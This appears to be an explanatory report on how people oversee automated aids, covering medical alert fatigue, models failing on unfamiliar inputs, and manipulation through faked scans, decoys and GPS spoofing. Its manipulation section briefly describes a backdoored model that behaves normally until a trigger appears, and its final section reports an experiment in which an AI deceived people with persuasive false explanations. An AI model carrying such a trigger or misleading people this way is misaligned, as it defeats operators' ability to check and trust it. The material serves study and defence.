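A model that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, made by the records company Epic, had worse numbers. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity)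 and correctly raised no alert in 83% of the others (its specificity). It would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and about 12% of those alerts would have been correct. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and still check for sepsis in the patients without alerts.

Intensive care has the highest alarm counts. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 beds in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but staff still heard about 187 alarms per bed per day. Experts reviewed nearly 13,000 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them to be false.

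These counts are more than a decade old, but newer monitors have brought the same problem to ordinary wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerting, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. Staff in some hospitals deliberately switched alarms off.

### Fatigue or good judgement

Doctors override most drug-safety alerts. Software raises these alerts when an order conflicts with the patient's allergies, other medicines or kidney function, and a doctor overrides one by going ahead with the order anyway. At one hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers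 at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

We cannot tell from an override rate alone whether doctors dismissed warnings out of fatigue or for good reason. Reports still often cite figures like these as proof of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing many that were false or irrelevant. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had already received the drug in question, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. A doctor who knows that the patient took the drug safely last month has good reason to dismiss the warning. Only about one alert in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the others concerned a related drug.

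The pattern of overrides is more informative than the rate. Doctors who weighed each alert should have dismissed more of those for drugs that the patient had already taken. In fact, doctors overrode 98.9% of these and 98.8% of the rest. They also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, compared with 98.9% for milder ones. Such similar rates suggest habit, which Masud and colleagues accept as an alternative explanation. Both explanations can be true, since doctors may have learned to override alerts automatically because doing so was nearly always right.

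To separate them, somebody has to establish which alerts mattered. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, had clinicians judge 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul against the patients' records. Only 28 were relevant to the patient. The doctors overrode 355 alerts, and the reviewers judged 340 of those overrides justified. The other 15 overrides were all of relevant alerts, so the doctors dismissed more than half of the relevant alerts.

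If we treat each alert as a recommendation, the doctors had a catch rate of about 98% and a false rejection rate of 54%, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. They could tell useful alerts from useless ones fairly well, but they had become very ready to reject them. A hospital that looked only at overrides would see that 96% of them were justified and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

These figures are rough because there were few relevant alerts and the reviewers often disagreed at first. Park and colleagues also chose types of alert that doctors frequently overrode. Their comparison with the computer logs is more reliable. The logs listed 182 of the alerts as accepted because the doctor had cancelled the order. But in at least 155 of those cases, the doctor had overridden the alert, often by entering the same prescription again within 48 hours.

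Researchers can also look for the conditions in which people respond less. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined more than a million clinical reminders that 112 primary care clinicians in New York received between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and a further 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians did not gradually stop accepting newly introduced reminders.

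This suggests the stream of alerts matters more than a busy day or the age of any single alert. But a repeated reminder is often useless, so ignoring it may again be good judgement. A stricter test would show two groups of clinicians the same important alerts among different numbers of irrelevant ones. If the group that saw more irrelevant alerts also dismissed more of the important ones, that would indicate fatigue.

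Asking people how fatigued they feel is a poor substitute. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one staff member said the alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, so they caused no fatigue. That hospital might score better on a fatigue questionnaire than one whose staff still try to read every alert.

### Air traffic controllers

False alarms do not always have this effect. Air traffic controllers get an automatic conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close, and investigators have partly blamed some collisions on controllers who had stopped believing these alerts. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts from several American control centres, 45% of which were false.

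Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Anyone measuring fatigue by the override rate would have wrongly counted much of this as fatigue.

The controllers had advantages that many operators lack. They could see the traffic themselves and had years of practice predicting conflicts, so the alert was a second opinion on something they were already watching. More than half of their alerts were also true, compared with 7% in the Seoul sample. The result is reassuring for experts who can check an alert at a glance, but less so for a graduate of a short course who depends on the alert to know where to look.

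### Fewer alerts and stronger ones

The simplest remedy is to remove unnecessary alerts. Masud and colleagues suggest that a hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy alerts because the patient has tolerated the drug before. Suppressing 70% would reduce the average from about 11 alerts per patient to about three.

They did not try this, and their data show a possible drawback. Of the 1,074 alerts that doctors accepted, 718 concerned drugs the patient had already received, so the broadest version of the rule would also have removed two-thirds of the alerts that led to a change. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary. The hospital would need to review those 718 cases, a manageable number, before switching the alerts off.

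Restricting an alert to people at higher risk also increases the share of alerts that are true, because the problem is more common among them. If a hospital ran the alert from the worked example only on patients with a 10% chance of the problem, two-thirds of the alerts would be true. However, patients outside that group would get no warning.

Another remedy is to make serious alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of results from a Shanghai hospital whose software sorted questionable prescriptions into three levels. Doctors could ignore a reminder. A warning required them to revise the prescription or give a reason, and a mandatory alert blocked the prescription until they revised it.

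| Level | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The reminders were almost useless, with about 100 notices for each prescription stopped. The hospital did not assign prescriptions to levels at random, so the difference between the levels does not show how much the extra effort achieved. Doctors may have revised more at the warning level because those prescriptions had clearer faults. The 97% does not reflect better judgement either, because the software would not issue those prescriptions unchanged.

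One change during the year suggests that the content of an alert can matter more than the number of alerts. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists corrected the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray, and alerts about it rose from two to four a month to about 3,000 in May. Even so, the share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. Over the year, the system stopped 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions and only 24% of everything else. A wrong dose is easy to verify and fix, so doctors had little reason to dispute these alerts.

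Pharmacists could also review a doctor's reasons for keeping a prescription after a warning, but if they didn't respond within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription anyway. They reviewed about 1% of all flagged prescriptions and approved most of those on which they reached a decision. If a pharmacist objected, the doctor could reject the objection and give a reason. Doctors did this for 60 prescriptions, and 58 of them went through.

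## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

A prescription alert goes off because somebody foresaw the problem and wrote a rule for it. An out-of-distribution input often sets off no alert because nobody foresaw it. The aid processes it like any other input and may report high confidence in a wrong answer.

### Why confidence can stay high

Developers usually test a model on data similar to its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* gives the example of a model trained only on images from one large specialist hospital. It may fail at a community hospital, where the scanners, contrast agents, patients and common diseases differ.

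Some inputs are stranger still, because they belong to no category the model has learned. If a model's only labels are "truck" and "launcher", it has to call a snowplough one or the other. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, describe this as the closed-world assumption, which treats every input as a member of some class in the training data. The model calculates a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two labels, the usual conversion is:

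confidence in "launcher" = 1 / (1 + e^−(L − T))

L and T are the scores for "launcher" and "truck". The formula uses only the difference between them and does not measure how closely the input resembles the training data.

Suppose a toy model judges vehicles by length alone. Its training vehicles were 5 to 11 metres long, and the launchers tended to be longer, so it learned a score difference of 2 × (length − 8) in favour of "launcher". Its confidence in "launcher" is 88% for a 9-metre vehicle and 99.8% for an 11-metre one. For a 20-metre lorry, far longer than anything in training, it is practically 100%. Image models are much more complicated, but *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* describes a similar problem in models of patient records, which often extrapolate in an uncontrolled way and can make confident predictions from little evidence.

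Strong recent models still confidently mislabel unfamiliar inputs. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that passed its developers' mock version of a British specialist exam. Given an artificial X-ray containing an apple-shaped object, the model confidently labelled the object a prosthesis, the closest thing it had learned. Developers can adjust a model so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but they make that adjustment using the data they have, so it may not hold for inputs unlike that data.

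### Maven outside the desert

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came mainly from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere.

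Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, the first algorithm had reached about 80%, which is higher than in later tests. The early algorithm only had to recognise broad categories such as people, vehicles and types of building, and the later tests may have been harder, so the difference doesn't mean Maven got worse.

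The detection rates below 30% in new terrain mentioned earlier come from Katrina Manson's 2026 book. According to The Wire China, the book also follows Maven's move from deserts to the South China Sea. CSIS writes that, by all accounts, the system has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises, but it gives no new accuracy figure. The 60% figure is therefore probably out of date, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement extends to snow or sea.

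If the 60% is the share of objects that Maven found, how the operator searches also matters. Suppose an area contains 100 military vehicles. A soldier who looks only at Maven's boxes can find at most 60 vehicles. An analyst who searches all the images finds 84, and if the analyst and the software miss vehicles independently, together they find about 94. If Maven's rate falls to 30% in snow, the soldier finds at most 30. The analyst and the software still find about 89, provided the snow doesn't hide vehicles from the analyst too. The soldier may not notice the drop in Maven's rate, because fewer boxes could also mean that the area contains fewer vehicles.

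### What an operator needs in order to notice

The operator needs to know what data the developers used to train the system. An operator who knows that the data came mostly from deserts can treat snow as a warning sign. This knowledge doesn't help with changes that people can't see, such as a new camera sensor or a different way of compressing video. Somebody who knows about those changes has to tell the operator.

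The soldier also needs access to the original video, and enough skill and time to interpret it independently. CSIS reports that human analysts remain responsible for validating Maven's labels and that the system makes this quick. Quick validation helps analysts correct wrong labels, but they must also search the unlabelled parts of the video for objects the system missed.

A record of recent performance can reveal a shift that nobody recognised in the images. Suppose again that the aid is right 98% of the time in the desert and 70% in snow. A unit verifies ten recommendations a day and warns its operators if two or more are wrong. This rule would trigger on 85% of days in snow and on fewer than 2% in the desert. If accuracy fell only to 95%, it would trigger on about 9% of days. The rule also requires somebody to find out what the ten vehicles really were, perhaps with a second sensor.

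Without such checks, people look for other evidence. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people judge a model by how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. In snow, the soldier might feel confident only about the vehicles in plain view, which the software probably labels correctly too. Agreement on those vehicles would be little evidence that the software labels the half-buried ones correctly.

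### Early experiments on reliance

*You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied what people do when the data shift. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin found that participants relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. Participants may have missed the shift, or they may have noticed that the cases had become harder and turned to the model for help without considering that they were harder for the model too.

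Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) got a more mixed result in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They tested online workers on three tasks, with 1,296 participants in each. In one task, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The models for these tasks were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, and half of the test cases were younger. In the third task, participants chose a person's profession from a biography, and the unfamiliar biographies were shorter than any in training. The procedure they describe does not include warning participants that some cases differed from the training data. The table shows how accurate people and models were on their own.

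| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, participants did worse than the model alone, whatever help they received. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, but they never did significantly better than the model.

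In the release task, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendants were young. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise where the model was more likely to be wrong. But the same drop appeared among participants who never saw the predictions, where "agreement" meant only that they happened to give the same answer, so suspicion of the model's advice can't explain the drop in that group. Participants who saw the predictions also agreed less with the correct ones. In the profession task, participants who saw wrong predictions followed them about as often on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones. Agreement changed in some tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish that anyone noticed when cases were unfamiliar.

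### Clinicians and unfamiliar cases

Studies of clinicians since 2025 show that an aid can help with unfamiliar patients and still cause particular errors. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial tool on 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones fragile and often makes them look unusual. The developers had not specifically trained the tool on such patients. Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging read the X-rays alone, then read them with the tool at least eight weeks later.

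The radiologists were right in 83.4% of examinations alone and 90.7% with the tool, which was itself right in 74.8%. The gain came mainly from fewer false positives. On single images, the tool raised 31 and the average radiologist 32, but with the tool the radiologists raised 14. The tool and the radiologists probably raised false positives on different images, so when the tool drew no box, the radiologist had a useful reason to look again. Some of the gain could also have come from reading the same images a second time.

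The missing boxes also did harm. The tool missed 80 of the 206 fractures, and the share of all fractures that the radiologists located fell from 79.9% to 77.1%, or about six fractures each. In one boy's leg, the tool found none of three fractures, and some radiologists then withdrew correct answers about two of them. The radiologists knew the study's design, so they probably knew that these were unusual patients, but Pauling and colleagues did not measure whether they expected the tool to be less reliable. About three-quarters of the radiologists' changes to their readings moved towards the tool's answer.

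In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) gave physicians an AI aid that looked for only eight kinds of abnormality, without telling them what it covered. With its help, 13 American physicians found 88.5% of these abnormalities, up from 54.2%, and raised fewer false alarms. But they followed the aid in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. A physician who doesn't know the list might also take a clear result as reassurance about abnormalities that aren't on it. The study can't show whether this happened, because it scored only the eight kinds the aid covered.

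In another study, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 throat biopsies with and without an AI model. The display gave the model's confidence as a percentage and marked it as high or low. The pathologists found 88.8% of invasive cancers with the model and 82.7% without it, but some followed its wrong advice despite a low-confidence warning on the screen.

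They still missed a cancer in 35 readings, and the model was also wrong in 19 of these. Those 19 came from only six slides, which showed damage, awkward cuts or an unusual presentation, such as cancer beneath normal surface tissue. In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had made the correct diagnosis without the model. The model's confidence was appropriately low for all six slides, but the low-confidence label helped only readers who knew how to respond to it. The less experienced pathologists accepted badly wrong answers despite the label, while the specialists' mistakes were milder.

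### When conditions change for the operator too

The accuracy figures from Liu and colleagues are also relevant to the earlier assumption that an operator's catch rate stays the same when the aid gets worse. Without help, people were about five percentage points less accurate on young defendants than on older ones, and about five points more accurate on short biographies than on long ones. The conditions that lowered the model's accuracy therefore also lowered people's accuracy in the two defendant tasks, and possibly raised it in the biography task.

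The difference can be large. An operator with a catch rate of 0.80 and a false rejection rate of 0.10 keeps the team at 87% accuracy when the aid falls to 70%. If snow also hides the wheels from the operator and halves the catch rate, team accuracy is:

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75

If the snow instead makes the operator more cautious but no less perceptive, the catch rate might rise to 0.90 and the false rejection rate to 0.20. The team would then be right 83% of the time, slightly less often than before, even though the operator caught more errors.

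### Software that flags unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also add a detector that warns the operator when an input is unlike the training data. One simple method measures how far the input lies from that data. If the vehicles in the toy example averaged 8 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 20-metre lorry lies eight standard deviations from the average, so the detector flags it even though the classifier's confidence is close to 100%. For images, the detector can measure distance between the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them. Another method is to include unrelated objects in training so that the model learns to give them low confidence.

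Somebody must then choose the score above which the detector flags an input. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
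| 1.0 | 84 | 143 | 37% |
| 1.64 | 64 | 45 | 59% |
| 2.33 | 37 | 9 | 80% |

A lower threshold misses fewer unfamiliar inputs but produces more false flags. As with other alerts, the rarer unfamiliar inputs are, the smaller the share of flags that are correct. Developers can measure false flags on the data they have, but they can only guess at the misses because they have no representative sample of the inputs they failed to foresee.

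*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) places a detector for unfamiliar inputs before the model and sends every flagged case to a person. This order matters because the software that normally assigns cases to the person or the model also learned from the old data, so it is also less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

Flagging whether inputs resemble the training data can improve people's judgement. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an AI's numerical predictions, and should have made larger adjustments when the inputs were unlike the training data. Participants who saw both familiar and unfamiliar inputs adjusted the predictions for each too similarly, and their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one kind. A warning on unfamiliar inputs reduced the error by 35% on average, and adding a mark of approval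 on familiar ones brought the reduction to 49%. The warnings also helped with values just outside the training range, which are easy to overlook.

People may leave errors uncorrected even when every one is flagged. Harris and colleagues told 130 online workers, who were not trained analysts, that a model could classify only cats and dogs. The workers had 18 seconds to check 15 images, five of which had wrong labels. All five had a yellow border, which indicated low confidence. When the errors were on images of cats and dogs, people corrected 4.57 of the five on average. When the errors were on images of other animals, such as squirrels, people worked slightly faster and said they understood the model better, but corrected only 4.25. Harris and colleagues suggest that these people may have become complacent, though they warn that such a small difference could be due to chance. Every group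 saw the borders, so the experiment doesn't show how much the flags helped.

Displaying uncertainty can also increase people's trust in the aid. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, a 2026 trial with nine physicians, an uncertainty display raised trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are an improvement if the physicians spent their time on the uncertain areas, but not if they took the display itself as a sign of quality.

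A flag also doesn't show whether the recommendation is wrong. If the detector flags 100 trucks in the snow and the aid is right about 70 of them, a soldier who rejects every flagged label will be wrong 70 times, and one who accepts them all will be wrong 30 times. To do better, the soldier has to work out from the video what each vehicle is.

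## Recognising manipulation

A soldier who identifies a vehicle from video assumes that nobody has faked or altered the video or the vehicle to mislead them. An opponent who wants the soldier to waste a missile or spare a real launcher can interfere at several points, and the soldier sees something different in each case.

The opponent can alter or stage the input, for example with a plywood launcher, an edited image or a false navigation signal. The software may still work exactly as its developers intended. Only a flaw in the fake or a conflict with another source of information can expose the deception.

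Someone can also tamper with the model before anyone uses it, so that it behaves normally until an input contains a particular feature. The soldier would then see a real truck with a wrong label, and could reject the label like any other error. But the model's record would be misleading, because passing 10,000 tests without the feature doesn't show what the model does when the feature appears.

Finally, the output can be wrong but persuasive. A language model might support the label "launcher" with a fluent paragraph about the vehicle's shape and route. The video is genuine and contradicts the label, but the paragraph gives the soldier reasons to discount what the video shows.

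### When agreement stops being evidence

Checking an aid works best when the operator and the aid make different mistakes. Suppose that each labels 90% of vehicles correctly as "truck" or "launcher", and that their errors are independent. They agree on 82 vehicles in 100, and only one of those 82 labels is wrong:

0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2%

An opponent has no reason to leave this to chance, and will prefer decoys that look right to people and software alike. If five vehicles in every 100 are decoys of this kind, the soldier and the aid agree on all five, and the share of agreed labels that are wrong rises about sixfold:

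(0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05) ≈ 7.2%

The soldier would not notice the change, because agreement looks the same in both cases. A detector for unfamiliar inputs may not help either, since a good decoy resembles the launchers in the training data.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that altering a medical image in ways too faint for people to see can make a model give a wrong diagnosis, but a radiologist may catch the error easily because the visible anatomy hasn't changed. Manipulation is harder to recognise when someone has changed the anatomy in the image.

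### Scans with tumours added or removed

Mirsky and colleagues (2019) tested this harder case in *CT-GAN* on three radiologists with two to seven years of experience. The radiologists read 80 complete lung scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. Adding tumours deceived the radiologists 99.2% of the time, and removing tumours deceived them 95.8% of the time. The alterations also fooled a screening model that had won a major competition, so a radiologist who used that model for a second opinion would have received the same wrong answer.

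The researchers then explained the deception and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. Its success rate fell to 70% for added tumours but only to 90% for removed ones. The warning helped little with removals. In their individual judgements, the radiologists identified 2 of 30 removed tumours and reported removals in 5 of 23 places where nothing had been removed. A suspicious reader can examine an added tumour, but a good removal leaves what looks like healthy tissue.

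These rates are rough because they come from only three readers, and they also depend on the quality of the fakes. One of the radiologists recognised all ten scans with crudely pasted tumours as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. A course that used only crude examples could leave trainees too confident about detecting better fakes.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether training helps radiologists recognise altered mammograms. They altered mammograms to insert or remove signs of cancer, and the altered versions fooled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists judged whether each of 436 images was real, and half were fake. The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, each with an image showing the differences, and judged 440 new images.

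| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Fakes identified before training | Fakes identified after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (less than 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught more fakes but also called 51% of the real images fake, up from 35%. This reader's sensitivity (d′) was about 0.4 both before and after training, so the training made them more suspicious but no better at telling real images from fake ones. Reader 5, the least experienced, got worse. The readers trained by looking at examples without any guidance, and an instructor who explained what to look for might have produced better results.

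### X-rays made by AI

Two 2026 studies tested whether radiologists recognise images that AI has generated from scratch. Tordjman and colleagues (2026) asked 17 radiologists from six countries to diagnose 154 X-rays and rate their quality. ChatGPT had generated half of the X-rays, but only seven of the radiologists noticed that the set included AI-generated images.

Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy. On chest X-rays from a specialised image generator, they reached 70%. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that published the study, gives individual scores from 58% to 92% on the ChatGPT images and reports no link between score and years of experience. The fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones and unusually clean fractures. Developers can try to remove these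 signs, so a course that teaches them may soon be out of date.

Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams ran a larger test with 182 radiologists, who each saw 20 AI-generated images and 10 real ones. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, the radiologists identified 75.0% of the fakes and 83.4% of the real images. CT scans were harder (70%) than X-rays (91%), although with so few images the difference may reflect the particular ones chosen. Experience again made no difference.

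These rates would be of little use in a hospital where fakes are rare. If 10 images in 10,000 were fake, radiologists would flag seven or eight of the fakes and about 1,660 real images, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

Both studies also withheld the radiologist's best defence, the patient's earlier scans and clinical notes. Zhou and colleagues note that these can reveal an image that belongs to somebody else or doesn't come from a real person. A small alteration to the patient's own scan is harder to detect this way, because the rest of the anatomy still matches. But a large tumour that was present in March and gone by June without treatment should prompt questions, even if the June scan looks flawless.

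### Decoys on the battlefield

The plywood launcher has real counterparts. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted them and passed on their positions, and according to Ukrainian officials the replicas drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. The report does not mention image-recognition software, so the replicas deceived people. Software trained on pictures of real launchers might well have made the same mistake, since the replicas copied the features that identify a launcher from above.

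Another kind of disguise fools software but not people. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a detection system on US Marines walking around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

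A person watching the whole picture adds a great deal here, because they would have seen the Marines at once. A soldier who checks only the areas the software has marked would have missed them, because it did not mark the cardboard box. Looking harder at the same video may not help the soldier recognise a wooden HIMARS. The soldier has to ask why a valuable launcher is standing in the open, or whether anybody has seen it move.

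### False navigation signals

Aviation has the most experience with manipulated inputs in everyday work. In GPS spoofing, someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver calculate a false position or time. A GPS receiver is simpler than an AI model, but like the operator of an AI model, the crew depends on an output they can't check by looking at it.

CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the air traffic control industry's trade body, dates the sharp rise in satellite navigation interference to August 2023. It attributes the incidents mainly to flights over or near conflict zones, where airliners are affected without being the target. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day that summer, up from 300 earlier in the year. The report drew on 950 people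 from across the industry and a survey of almost 2,000 flight crew.

Crews noticed some effects immediately. According to the business aviation association NBAA, the cockpit clock may show the wrong time or the GPS position may freeze. Terrain alarms sounded "pull up" while aircraft were cruising far above any mountain. Such an alarm is easy to doubt, just as an operator would easily doubt the label "submarine" for an object on a desert road.

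Crews did not always notice more plausible errors. OPSGROUP found that aircraft had turned off course without clear indication of spoofing, and that crews often did not know until an air traffic controller told them. Some flights entered restricted or military airspace. In an earlier briefing, OPSGROUP (2023) described navigation failures after take-off from Tel Aviv that led aircraft towards Lebanon. Several crews reported nearly landing on the wrong parallel runway because the map on their display had shifted slightly.

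The controllers could help because their radar did not depend on the aircraft's GPS. In one region, they had to give headings to spoofed aircraft 382 times in six months. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes a flight software company that recommends two other cross-checks, ground-based radio beacons and inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements.

A second source is useful only if the false signal has not reached it too. GPS feeds at least 16 aircraft systems, and on some aircraft it also corrects the inertial system. OPSGROUP found that many pilots believed they could protect the terrain alarm by disconnecting GPS from the flight computer. According to its crew guidance, this protects only the flight computer's position, and the alarm still uses the false signal. After the aircraft leaves the affected area, a receiver can also look normal but still contain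 false data. Crews therefore need to know how the instruments depend on one another, which they can't learn by comparing displays that all agree.

### What pilots do in a simulator

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots false heading, distance and speed readings on three short flights. No alarm sounded, and all 30 seem to have assumed at first that an instrument had failed. The most experienced students took 42 seconds on average to respond, compared with 52 for beginners, and were more likely to call for help by radio when unsure. But a fast response did not always mean a correct diagnosis, and some pilots began the wrong emergency procedure while ignoring instruments that still worked.

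The students' first guess, a faulty instrument, was a better explanation than spoofing for two of the flights. In those flights, the researchers falsified the airspeed, which aircraft normally measure from air pressure instead of satellite signals. On the flight that led pilots towards the wrong airport, they could see the conflict by comparing the main display with the map, which still showed the aircraft's true position. Across all three flights, the students spent about 71% of their viewing time on the main flight data.

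An earlier experiment, reported in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018), tested whether a warning would help. Pilots followed a radio beacon on the approach to Munich. For about half of them, the beacon falsely indicated that they had already flown over it, and pilots who believed it turned too early. On one of two test flights, a controller warned each pilot that a cyberattack might have compromised the aircraft's systems.

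| | Correct approach with a warning | Correct approach without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon manipulated | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Beacon normal | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The warning was associated with three more successes when it was true and three more failures when it was false. At those rates, a warning would have to be true nearly half the time to do more good than harm. The groups were so small that chance could explain either difference, but Reader 2 showed a similar pattern, becoming suspicious of genuine mammograms as well as fake ones. The controller's warning did not say which system to doubt or what to use instead. A warning that named the beacon and suggested another beacon might have prevented some of the failures.

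An attacker can also benefit from an operator's suspicion. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) exposed 30 airline pilots to repeated false alarms from the system that prevents mid-air collisions. Most pilots began to turn the system down after an average of four or five false instructions. By the end of the flight, 15 had switched off its instructions to climb or descend, and another 11 had switched off all its alerts. These decisions were reasonable, since the alarms were false and following them meant sudden manoeuvres, but they left 26 of the 30 aircraft with less protection against a real collision.

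The same pilots coped better with false guidance to the runway. Twenty-six of the 30 abandoned the first approach, at an average height of about 930 feet, and the other four landed safely by eye. They could compare the guidance with their height, the lights beside the runway and the view outside. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not which kind to expect or when. Several said bad weather would have made this attack harder to recognise.

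Outside the simulator, OPSGROUP found that crews had begun to distrust terrain alarms and respond to them late. Some had stopped reporting spoofing because they saw it so often. These habits would greatly help an attacker who wanted pilots to ignore a real alarm, although nobody designed the interference to affect airline crews this way.

### Persuasive wrong answers

A convincing argument can mislead an operator even when the input is genuine. In a 2024 experiment, Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 1,192 people to judge whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI that sometimes deceived them. People believed false headlines more when the AI explained its wrong verdict than when it gave the verdict alone. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Explanations were less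 convincing when their reasons did not support their conclusion.

Headlines are a hard case because most readers can't check them on the spot. The physicians in the earlier experiment on rare blood diseases knew far more, yet the model's reasoning didn't protect them from its biased answers. Neither experiment shows how a trained analyst would respond to a false explanation of a drone video.

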